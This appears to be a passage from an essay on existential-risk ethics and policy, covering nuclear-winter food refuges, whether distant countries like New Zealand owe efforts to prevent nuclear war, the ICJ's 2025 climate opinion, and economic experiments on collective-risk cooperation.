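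For a larger famine, the world would need new sources of food. Jehn discussed seaweed, greenhouses, protein from microbes, and moving crops to places that suit them in the new climate. He thought that growing enough food would be physically possible with current technology, and that trade and coordination would be the hard part. This is optimistic, because no one has tested most crops in the dim light of a nuclear winter, though growth-chamber trials are under way. A country in the southern hemisphere could run field trials now and publish the results, which would help everyone at a modest cost.

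Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, have looked for places where an industrial society might survive. In 2020 they published a ranking of island refuges for extreme pandemics, with Australia first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. In 2023 they asked which islands could survive a long loss of sunlight. They first checked whether each could feed itself through a severe nuclear winter, then compared the candidates on other measures of resilience. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best.

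Boyd and Wilson then examined New Zealand more closely and were less reassured. It has food, but its energy supply is precarious and it can't make many of the parts its machines need. They feared that a failure in one of these systems could bring society down quickly even if nobody was starving. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have far less industry to lose, but they would be less able to help others rebuild. Australia and New Zealand might manage better together if they agreed in advance what each would make.

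Countries hit by nuclear weapons would lose much of their manufacturing, including production of the fertiliser and pesticides that farmers elsewhere rely on. Surviving industry could therefore be as valuable as food. A fertiliser plant in the southern hemisphere might save more lives than a warehouse of grain, because it would raise harvests every year.

### Prevention and survival

Preventing a nuclear war protects every country, but preparing to survive one mostly benefits the country that prepares. This affects what a self-interested government will choose. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance over the next decade of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people worldwide, and that the nuclear winter would kill half of the 5 million people in one country. For the same price, that country's government can buy food stocks that would lower the death rate at home from 50 to 30 per cent,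 or diplomacy that would lower the chance of war by 1 in 10,000.

| | Expected lives saved at home | Expected lives saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Food stocks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Diplomacy | 250 | 500,000 |

Grain stocks save 40 times as many of the country's own people as diplomacy to prevent war, but the diplomacy saves 50 times as many people overall. A government that counts only its own citizens will choose the stocks. Their results are also easier to show, because the government can count the grain it stores but has no way to count the wars it prevents.

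Some survival measures also help outsiders. Anyone can copy a published method for growing food in the cold, and a country with its own stocks has less reason to outbid poorer ones for the last shipments of wheat. Later generations would also gain if one surviving society kept the universities and factories needed to rebuild. But other measures can protect one country while harming others. If Australia banned wheat exports to feed its own people through a bad year, there would be less wheat for Indonesia, which buys much of its supply abroad.

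Planning to survive a catastrophe is also a poor substitute for preventing it when no place is safe. An island with good farms and a closed border has a real chance of surviving a virus or soot that blocks sunlight, but its farms and border would not protect it from an AI system that could act anywhere and had the goal of killing everyone.

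## Whether distant countries have a duty to act

New Zealand is a rich country with no nuclear weapons. It lies far from any likely nuclear battlefield, and its law has barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports since 1987. Suppose other governments ask it to spend $100 million over ten years on preventing nuclear war, through diplomacy, research and help with inspections. Agreeing would be generous and perhaps wise, but whether refusing would be wrong depends on when a country's exposure to harm, or its power to prevent harm, creates a duty to act.

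### Exposure to harm

A nuclear war could cut off New Zealand's imported fuel and medicines even if its farms survived. New Zealand therefore has a reason to want such a war prevented, but that reason is only prudence, like a farmer's reason to insure a crop. A farmer who doesn't insure takes a foolish risk but doesn't wrong other farmers.

A government is slightly different because it acts for other people. New Zealand's government may well owe it to New Zealanders to prepare for a nuclear winter. But New Zealanders can vote to spend the money on something else, and people in Peru have no grounds for complaint if New Zealand prepares badly.

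If New Zealand's harvests and imports were certain to survive any nuclear war, the country would have no selfish reason to prevent one, yet billions of people elsewhere could still starve. If it would still have a duty to help prevent the war, that duty can't depend on the risk to New Zealand itself.

Exposure to a risk gives a country a claim against those who endanger it, and it would be strange if that exposure also gave it a duty to act. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) points out that talks about nuclear weapons have centred on the nine states that have them and left most of the world with little say. A country in that position can fairly demand to be heard.

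New Zealand has a duty to other countries only if it can reduce the risk without taking on an unreasonable burden. There must also be some reason why the task falls to New Zealand.

### Four grounds

Philosophers who write about climate change have proposed several such reasons. Burkett (2025), in *The Paris Agreement and Taking Up the Slack*, held that the United States has a duty to fight climate change whether the duty is based on contribution, benefit or ability. Writers on existential risk tend to say less about contribution. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, observed that they often avoid assigning blame because they don't want to divide people politically, whereas historical blame is perhaps the most prominent topic in writing on climate justice. If nobody discusses blame, more of the work will seem to fall on countries that can help, including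 ones that did nothing to cause the danger.

**Contribution to the risk** is the least controversial ground, since few people deny that those who endanger others owe them something. It applies most strongly to the nuclear-armed states. New Zealand has contributed very little, so its main duty on this ground is not to add to the risk, which it already meets. Australia is a harder case because its defence policy relies on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that wants an ally to keep such weapons on its behalf has some responsibility for the risk they create.

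**Benefit** here means becoming safer through other people's efforts. In climate debates it usually means having gained from the emissions that did the damage. If several countries pay for nuclear inspectors and New Zealand is safer as a result, it may owe part of the cost, much as a flatmate who eats the shared dinners should help buy the food. Philosophers call this principle fair play, and H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls defended versions of it.

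Robert Nozick objected that giving people a benefit they never asked for doesn't oblige them to give something in return. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that a resident who has enjoyed listening must give up a day to run it. New Zealand likewise can't decline the benefit of a lower risk of nuclear war. One reply is that almost everyone wants to survive, so it is reasonable to assume that New Zealand would have asked for this benefit. But a duty of fair play also requires a joint effort to contribute to. If the nuclear-armed states are doing nothing to reduce the danger, New Zealand has no such effort to join. Nor does it owe them anything for merely not using their weapons, since nobody owes others something for refraining from harming them.

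A duty based on **ability to pay** doesn't depend on who caused the danger. In "Famine, Affluence and Morality", Peter Singer compared affluent people to a passer-by who could easily wade into a pond to save a drowning child. By this reasoning, New Zealand plainly has a duty to do something for people in danger elsewhere. Whether it has a duty to do something about nuclear war is less clear, because the $100 million could buy bed nets against malaria instead. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, distinguished duties that a person can fulfil in only one way from discretionary duties, which leave the choice of means open. Ability to pay by itself seems to create a discretionary duty.

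**A capability others lack** can place the duty on one country in particular. If only one person near the pond can swim, that person has to go in. On Finley's account, what each rescuer owes depends on their abilities, how much help people need, how much of a burden they can reasonably be asked to bear, and how much others can be expected to do. If two nuclear powers in a crisis would accept only New Zealand as a go-between, it could hardly refuse. But Ireland, Austria and Switzerland could also mediate, so New Zealand will rarely be the only option. One of its more unusual assets, southern farmland for testing nuclear-winter crops, would help people survive a war but do little to prevent one.

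| Ground | United States | Australia | New Zealand | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the risk | Heavily | Somewhat, by relying on American weapons | Hardly at all | No |
| Benefits if the risk falls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Has a capability others lack | Control of its own weapons | Influence as a close ally | Perhaps, as a trusted go-between | Probably not |

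New Zealand's duty to act rests mostly on its ability to pay, and it covers nuclear war only if New Zealand can do something useful about it.

### Whether a small contribution matters

New Zealand could reply that its $100 million would almost certainly change nothing. Parfit invented several examples to test this kind of excuse. In one, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of helpers each have a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally. If there are 1,000 men, each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, which he wouldn't notice. But if every helper kept their pint for that reason, the men would get nothing.

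In a darker example, each of many torturers presses a button that makes the pain of each of many victims imperceptibly worse. The victims end up in agony, although no single torturer has made a difference that any victim could feel. Parfit concluded that we shouldn't ignore tiny effects when they reach very large numbers of people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed but found his main arguments highly questionable, including one that relied on the claim that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. This dispute matters less for nuclear war, because a small contribution to preventing it gives each person a slightly better chance of avoiding something they would certainly notice.

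In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit thought that we sometimes have to consider what a group does together to explain why its members act wrongly. By *What We Together Do* (1988), he thought this was a mistake, and that the effects of single acts are enough to explain this if we take proper account of chances.

He gave the example of ten miners trapped by rising water, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two saves five on average, so a rescuer should close the third, even though one of the others would certainly save more. The decision should depend on the expected result, which is the sum of each possible benefit multiplied by its chance, minus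 the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its chance.

Now suppose New Zealand's $100 million has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion people. The expected benefit is

5,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 500 lives,

or one life for every $200,000. If the same effort also had a 1 in 20 million chance of provoking such a war, perhaps by upsetting a delicate negotiation, the net benefit would fall to 250 lives at $400,000 each. American agencies would consider either a bargain, since they value one life at about $14 million.

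If the war would kill half of New Zealand's 5 million people, the expected benefit at home is only a quarter of a life saved, so self-interest couldn't justify the spending at these odds.

The spending compares less favourably with malaria bed nets, which by a common estimate save a life for roughly $5,000. To do as much good, the $100 million would need a 1 in 250,000 chance of preventing the war, 40 times the chance assumed here. The calculation shows that a tiny chance of preventing the war can be worth paying for, but nobody can measure such odds, so it doesn't show that New Zealand has that chance.

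Some efforts succeed only if enough countries take part. For example, a treaty might save a million lives but take effect only after a certain number of countries ratify it. If New Zealand has a 1 in 100 chance of casting the deciding ratification, its expected contribution is 10,000 lives. Once enough countries have ratified the treaty, another ratification does nothing more to bring it into force. Parfit accepted that when an effort has no chance of reaching its threshold, a lone contributor can make things slightly worse by taking on a pointless burden.

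On Parfit's later view, then, New Zealand has no duty to join an effort if its contribution has no chance of helping. Erskine's idea of shared responsibility might require New Zealand to take part anyway. The two views agree in most real cases, since a government can rarely be certain that its help would be useless.

Parfit also warned against choosing a task by one's share of the credit. Suppose four people can save 100 miners by standing on a platform together. One of them could instead save ten people elsewhere, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. Leaving saves ten more lives, even though it lowers that rescuer's share of the credit from 25 lives to ten. A small country may likewise do more good by taking on a neglected task than by joining an effort that already has enough support.

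### When others don't do their part

Suppose New Zealand's fair share of the cost of a joint programme is $100 million, but the countries that should cover half the total pay nothing. Each of the others would have to pay double to keep the programme going. Does New Zealand now owe $200 million?

The philosopher Liam Murphy would say that distant countries have no duty to act. He sees helping others as a collective responsibility and, according to a review of his *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, holds that people who do their part shouldn't face greater demands because others fail to do theirs.

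The obvious objection is that the victims shouldn't have to suffer for those failures either. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a short reply to Murphy, adds that their suffering is far worse than having to contribute slightly more. Singer also thought that people should give more than their fair share if doing so would prevent more suffering.

Finley accepted that the extra burden is unfair but blamed the people who shirk. Suppose two swimmers could each easily save one drowning child. One does nothing, so the other saves both with great difficulty. The idle swimmer has wronged a child by failing to rescue her, and has also wronged the other swimmer by leaving her with too much to do. The other swimmer was right to save both children and has good reason to complain.

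Countries that refuse to pay might offer an excuse that Finley also considered. Six children are drowning, and each of three swimmers can easily save two and can save at most three. The first swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Smith points out that if he alone had joined in, the first swimmer would still have needed to save three, so he didn't add to her burden. Jones can say the same. Finley answered that Smith and Jones each contribute to her burden, just as, on Alvin Goldman's account of voting, everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory even if no single vote decides it.

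Finley gives a real example involving distant countries. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy ran a naval rescue programme that saved some 200,000 people in about a year, then asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. The EU's border agency took over with an operation that critics said put border control ahead of rescue. Even so, other EU countries seem to have accepted that they owed Italy something. Finland, for example, had no ships in the right place but could still help pay for Italy's.

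Hohl and Roser (2011) grant in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* that it is unfair for some countries to do other countries' share, but deny that this settles whether they should when dangerous climate change violates human rights. *A Changing Moral Climate* concludes that capable states should cut their emissions by more than they would have to if every country did its share.

Critics also worry that a duty to take up the slack rewards shirkers, who can count on more conscientious people to step in. Finley replied that shirkers have the same duty even if they can predict what others will do. He admitted that he had no answer to the complaint that people will simply feel more tempted to shirk. He also didn't say how much slack the willing must take up, though he cited Keith Horton's suggestion that the unfairness counts for more as the extra burden grows. That seems reasonable, and it would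 allow New Zealand to owe $200 million when half the money is missing without owing billions when nearly all of it is.

For nuclear war, the argument covers only part of what needs doing. Any country can make up for another's missing emission cuts by cutting more itself, but New Zealand can't stand down Russian missiles if Russia refuses to. It can make up for others' inaction only in shared work such as research and inspections, though it can also put pressure on states that don't comply. McLaughlin suggested that the worst possible outcomes of climate change affect which forms of protest and resistance people may use against those who fail to act. Governments could ask a similar question about sanctions and boycotts.

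### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The main legal rule in this area goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes crossed into the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal decided that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The International Court of Justice extended the idea in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other states and of areas that belong to no state.

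An article on Verfassungsblog explains that the rule obliges a government to act in a certain way, which lawyers measure by a standard called due diligence. A government meets this standard by doing everything in its power, whether or not the harm occurs, and can be responsible for doing too little even if no harm follows.

On 23 July 2025, the Court applied this rule to climate change in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested. The judges unanimously agreed that states have binding duties to protect the climate, both under treaties and under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Due diligence requires governments to have laws that limit emissions and the means to enforce them, including against private companies. They must also assess risks and, where necessary, notify and consult other countries. The more likely and serious the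 harm, the more a government must do. It can't wait for certainty, because ignoring plausible signs of danger breaches its duty of due diligence.

How much each state must do also depends on "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The Court tied this principle, which comes from the climate negotiations, to a state's past and present emissions and to its resources. The principle therefore combines two of the four grounds, contribution and ability to pay. The Court noted that about 58 per cent of human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came before 1990, when industrialised countries were the main source. It also said that a country's duties grow as its economy does, and that even the poorest countries must do what they can. The principle affects how courts read existing duties but doesn't create new ones.

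The Court held in its opinion that the duty to prevent harm can cover an activity that is insignificant by itself, so the duty may still apply to countries with small emissions. An injured state can also pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing all the others. But to obtain compensation, it must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its own losses, which is harder for climate damage than for damage from a smelter across the border.

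Under the opinion, states also owe the duty to prevent climate harm to all other states. Lawyers call such obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). Any state may therefore demand that another stop a breach, but a state that hasn't been injured can't claim compensation for itself. This gives a distant country a right to object but doesn't require it to pay for anything.

The second duty, to cooperate, applies to every state. No state has to sign any particular treaty, but all must make continuing efforts in good faith to act together and can't treat what they do as purely voluntary.

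### What has followed

The opinion isn't binding, so its effect depends largely on what governments and other courts do with it. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a Vanuatu-led resolution that calls on all states to comply with the duties the Court identified. The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028.

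After the vote, Secretary-General António Guterres said that those least responsible for climate change were suffering most from it, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026). Three of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against the resolution. The United States objected that it treated a non-binding opinion as if it created obligations, and that so broad a rule would interfere with each country's right to run its own energy policy. The resolution, like the opinion, isn't binding, and Vanuatu stressed that it doesn't assign responsibility to any particular state.

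### Beyond climate change

These rules mainly bind the countries where a harm originates. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a body of international lawyers, noted that the Court derives the duty to prevent cross-border harm from the diligence a state owes "in its territory". Climate change is unusual because every country contributes to it. New Zealand's cows and cars add to global warming, but it has no nuclear warheads, so a duty to control dangerous activities at home requires almost nothing of it to prevent nuclear war.

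The rule applies more easily to the nuclear-armed states. Soot from burning cities would cross borders as the smelter's fumes did, but on a vastly larger scale. In 1996 the Court also said that states have an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce this obligation in 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and in 2016 the Court dismissed them because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. So far, a distant country's right to object has been hard to use.

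Extending the rules to other existential risks means arguing by analogy, since the 2025 opinion is about greenhouse gases. The analogy is fairly close for a laboratory that lets a dangerous pathogen escape across a border. It is weaker for an AI system, which could do enormous damage without harming the environment in the usual sense. Commentary on Völkerrechtsblog highlighted the Court's acceptance that plausible risks are enough to require action and that harm can build up from many states' acts. Both points would help a lawyer apply the same reasoning to AI or biotechnology. *Due regard for future generations* argues that the rule against harming other states should protect people who will live later. The Court said that governments must give due regard to future generations' interests, though only when interpreting existing duties.

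The law is weakest against a state that creates no danger and merely fails to help. The duty to cooperate is the most promising basis for a complaint, but it would more plausibly require New Zealand to join talks in good faith than to spend $100 million. The closest precedent is the Court's 2007 ruling that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in neighbouring Bosnia. How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends on its capacity to influence those likely to commit it, which depends partly on its distance from the events and its political links with the people involved. A similar rule for nuclear war would place real duties on the allies of nuclear-armed states. But the Court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it wasn't setting a general rule for other treaties.

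### Firms and professions

The moral grounds apply to more than governments. Bourban's *Mitigation Duties* identifies five families of agents with duties to limit climate change, and argues that individuals and organisations each have specific ones. For existential risks, contribution to the risk matters most for companies that create a hazard, such as AI developers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. International law applies to them mainly through their governments, which have to regulate them, but they have a moral duty whether or not their governments have done so.

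Ability to pay gives any very profitable company some reason to help, but, as with New Zealand, it doesn't determine which cause the company should support. A special capability gives a reason to address a particular risk. A company that sells synthetic DNA can spot a suspicious order before anyone else, and an engineer who finds a fault in a missile-warning system may be the only person in a position to report it. Their duties to act would be strong even if they had done nothing to create the danger.

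Firms and professions also differ in how they can make up for a member who doesn't do their share. If an employee neglects a safety check, the company can assign it to someone else, because it can make decisions as a group. Biologists as a profession can't do that unless they have an association or regulator that can divide up the work. Until they do, each biologist has to decide what to do about a careless colleague. In some cases, no one else can make up for the failure. For example, a careful DNA supplier can't screen the orders that go to a careless rival, although it can warn the authorities when it turns away a customer.

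Bakers and accountants would suffer as much as anyone from a nuclear war, but most of them can do little about it through their work beyond paying taxes. In this they resemble a distant country with no special capability. They may still have duties as voters, since their government might be able to do much more.

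## Whether countries contribute when others could pay

A government can accept that it has a duty to help and still wait for others to pay. Researchers can't test how 190 governments would behave with extinction at stake, so they have given small groups of people real money and observed whether they would pay to avoid a shared loss. Most players gave more than a purely selfish person would, but many groups still lost their money.

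### A target everyone knows

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experiments adapted. Six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, without talking to one another, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each, or €2 a round. If the group reached the target, the students kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability they had known from the start.

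Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 | Expected money left if everyone pays €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, the groups were right not to pay, because accepting the risk left them better off on average. At 50 per cent, paying made no difference on average. Only the 90 per cent game tests whether people will cooperate when they clearly should, and half the groups in that game failed, most of them narrowly.

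A group can fail this way if each player gives a little less than a fair share and hopes that others will make up the difference. Six players can add at most €24 in a round, so a group with only €90 after nine rounds can no longer reach the target, and nobody has a reason to pay in the tenth.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blamed these failures mainly on the rule against talking. Suppose the six players could sign a treaty to pay €20 each, and one then left. The other five could cut their total to €84, just low enough to shift the burden to the player who left. That player would have to pay the missing €36 or face a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Either choice would leave the player with an expected €4, compared with €20 for staying in the treaty, so nobody gains by leaving.

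### When nobody knows the threshold

Countries facing a real hazard don't know exactly how much they must contribute to prevent it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a 2014 experiment in which Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied how precisely players knew the threshold for avoiding a loss. Groups of ten contributed poker chips, and every player lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. When players knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, 80 per cent of groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, 40 per cent did. With a range of 140 to 160 or wider, every group failed.

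Those players contributed only once, so they couldn't respond to what others had done. Hurlstone and colleagues used ten rounds again, with 240 people in groups of six at an Australian university. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, though neither was binding. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average group contribution | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
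|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $84 and $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Between $0 and $240, then between $108 and $132 | $124 | 61% |

The 90 per cent success rate in the first row supports Barrett's point about talking. The precise warning in the last row seems to have helped, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be luck. Even with that warning, only two of the ten groups paid enough to be completely safe, which would have taken $22 each instead of $20.

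The players also contributed much more than theory predicts. With the widest range, purely self-interested players would have contributed about $11 per group, but the real groups contributed almost nine times as much. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold.

### Why uncertainty brings back free riding

Barrett's theory explains why the width of the range matters so much. Suppose ten countries can each buy up to 20 units of safety at 1 per unit. If they buy too few in total, a catastrophe occurs and every country loses 50.

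If everyone knows that the threshold is 100 units and every other country buys 10, a country that buys only 9 saves 1 and loses 50, so no country wants to cheat. No country wants to pay alone either, because 20 units by themselves achieve nothing. A treaty that sets each country's share at 10 units solves this coordination problem.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That is worth 50/100 = 0.5 to the country that buys it and 5 to all ten together, but the unit costs 1. The countries are back in a prisoners' dilemma, and each leaves the purchase to the others. They buy nothing and lose 50 each, although buying 15 units each would have kept them all safe.

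In general, a country has reason to keep paying within the range if

L / R > c,

where L is its own loss from the catastrophe, R is the width of the range and c is the cost of a unit.

| Where the threshold could be | Loss to each country | Value of one more unit to the buyer | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 80 and 120 | 50 | 1.25 | Coordination |
| Between 50 and 150 | 50 | 0.50 | Prisoners' dilemma |
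| Between 50 and 150 | 200 | 2.00 | Coordination |

Barrett found that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less, because countries can act on the average loss they expect. He also found that knowing the threshold isn't enough if the loss is too small. In one of his examples, 20 countries would all be better off preventing a climate catastrophe that costs each more than 50. But a country gains by quitting unless the catastrophe costs each more than 420.5, partly because it still benefits from the slower warming that the others' cuts bring.

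For existential risks, the theory gives countries reasons both to free ride and to contribute. Uncertain thresholds favour free riding, and these thresholds are extremely uncertain. Nobody knows, for example, how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Some hazards have no threshold. Each precaution in a laboratory makes an escape a little less likely, which gives countries the same incentives as an uncertain threshold. But the loss would be enormous, which favours contributing, as in the last row of the table. Barrett discussed an extreme case, based on work by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the possible loss is unlimited and every country should therefore put its economy on a war footing whatever the others do.

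Which effect is stronger depends partly on a country's size. A country as large as the United States can gain by paying for a safety measure on its own, even when a country of 5 million people would lose by doing so. The theory therefore predicts very unequal contributions to existential safety.

Better science could narrow the range, but Hurlstone and colleagues warned that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. People also couldn't learn from an extinction and try again, as players could in Milinski's experiment. Anna Dreber, a researcher who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed could get better by playing again.

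### Pledges and public review

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relies on countries making pledges and reviewing one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach on 195 German students in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100.

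Above 50 chips, each additional red chip cut the chance of the loss by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the player who gave up €1 got back €0.45, while the group as a whole gained €2.25. Below 50 chips, a red chip returned only €0.25 to the whole group, so a player who contributed generously while others held back lost money without making anyone safer. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* applied the same reasoning to countries that cut their emissions alone.

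The students chose a group target, pledged their own contributions and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

Review led groups to choose higher targets and make bigger pledges, but it had little effect on what they paid. Grading at the end worked best. Contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84. Even this difference was only borderline statistically significant. In all four versions, contributions fell short of pledges and pledges fell short of targets. Students also graded themselves more generously than their classmates graded them.

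One or two free riders were usually enough to make a group fail. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had only one such player in total, while the six that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 each. Free riders gave little themselves and also led more cooperative players to give less in the second stage.

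*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, because willing players kept contributing after a bad start. Free riders did not change their behavior. Similar communication between governments may therefore do more to keep willing ones from giving up than to win over unwilling ones.

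### Leaving something for later groups

In all these games, the people who pay also benefit. But most of the benefit of lower existential risk may go to future generations, who can give nothing in return. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game built around this problem. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

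When players decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, even though they gained nothing by holding back. But only four of the 18 pools survived to a second group, and none lasted to the fourth. The minority who took more than 10 units caused most of the losses. For example, if three people take 10 units each and two take 20, the total is 70, which is enough to lose the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Every member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. If three people propose 10 and two propose 20, the median is 10, so the group takes 50 and the pool refills. All 20 pools with voting lasted until the game ended. The share of people who proposed 10 or less rose to 88 per cent, probably because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them.

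The vote had to bind everyone to protect the pool. In another version, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from the players' real choices, 84 per cent of pools survived 15 groups with full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent with partial voting.

Voting also seems to work when the threshold is uncertain. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023), Balmford, Marino and Hauser told some groups that the limit was 40 units and others only that it was between 30 and 50.

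| | Pools refilled, known limit | Pools refilled, uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without voting | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| With voting | 87.5% | 84.6% |

These results are less encouraging about states than about people, because a democracy can make all its citizens pay to protect future generations if most of them are willing, but no vote can bind all countries. Hauser and colleagues compared the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, to their partial vote. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) distinguishes the harm a country does to other countries from the harm living people do to later generations. Countries harmed by others can bargain over it in a treaty, but future people can't.

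### From students to governments

The stakes in these games were tiny. Hurlstone's players took home about $20 on average, including a fee for turning up, and Balmford's could earn a bonus of at most $1. It is easy to be generous to strangers when it costs 50 cents, but a government that restrains its AI industry could give up billions. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how many governments would cooperate from the 68 per cent who did in Hauser's game.

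Governments also spend other people's money. Unlike a student playing for themselves in an experiment, a minister who pays more than a fair share has to explain it to voters. Balmford and colleagues cited a 2016 experiment in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them.

Members of a group of five can see who is cheating, but free riding generally gets more tempting as groups grow. Countries also differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and the players who started with less gave up a larger share of their money.

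Other differences suggest that the games understate how much countries would contribute. Milinski's students played only ten rounds and couldn't speak to each other, while governments have embassies, trade with one another, remember how others have behaved, and can write treaties with penalties.

Barrett and Dannenberg said that a laboratory experiment can't predict what will happen under a real agreement, but it can compare one set of rules with another. Taken as comparisons, the experiments suggest that people contribute more when they know how much is enough and when others can't take advantage of them, and that public criticism is a weak substitute for either.

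### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much the rules matter. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and countries have eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals it originally covered. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Between 1990 and 2012, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half.

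Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. An outsider loses a few customers if five countries join, but it loses most of its market and its suppliers if 150 join, so joining becomes the better choice even for a government that cares nothing about ozone. The trade restrictions turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem, much as a known threshold does, except that negotiators created the incentive themselves.

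Kyoto had no such rule. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving. Barrett considered the lack of enforcement the main reason Kyoto failed. But all the countries that stayed for the whole first period met their targets, though some had to buy credits from others, and former communist countries met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed. Kyoto was therefore weakened more by letting countries stay out and requiring no cuts from fast-growing economies such as China than by members cheating.

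Trade restrictions were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country took part. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a fund paid the extra costs of poorer countries. Countries that restrain AI or give up nuclear weapons have no equally cheap substitute for them. The proposal that middle powers close their markets to AI models that fail safety tests also relies on trade restrictions, but countries would have a much stronger reason to stay out.

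### The first countries to join

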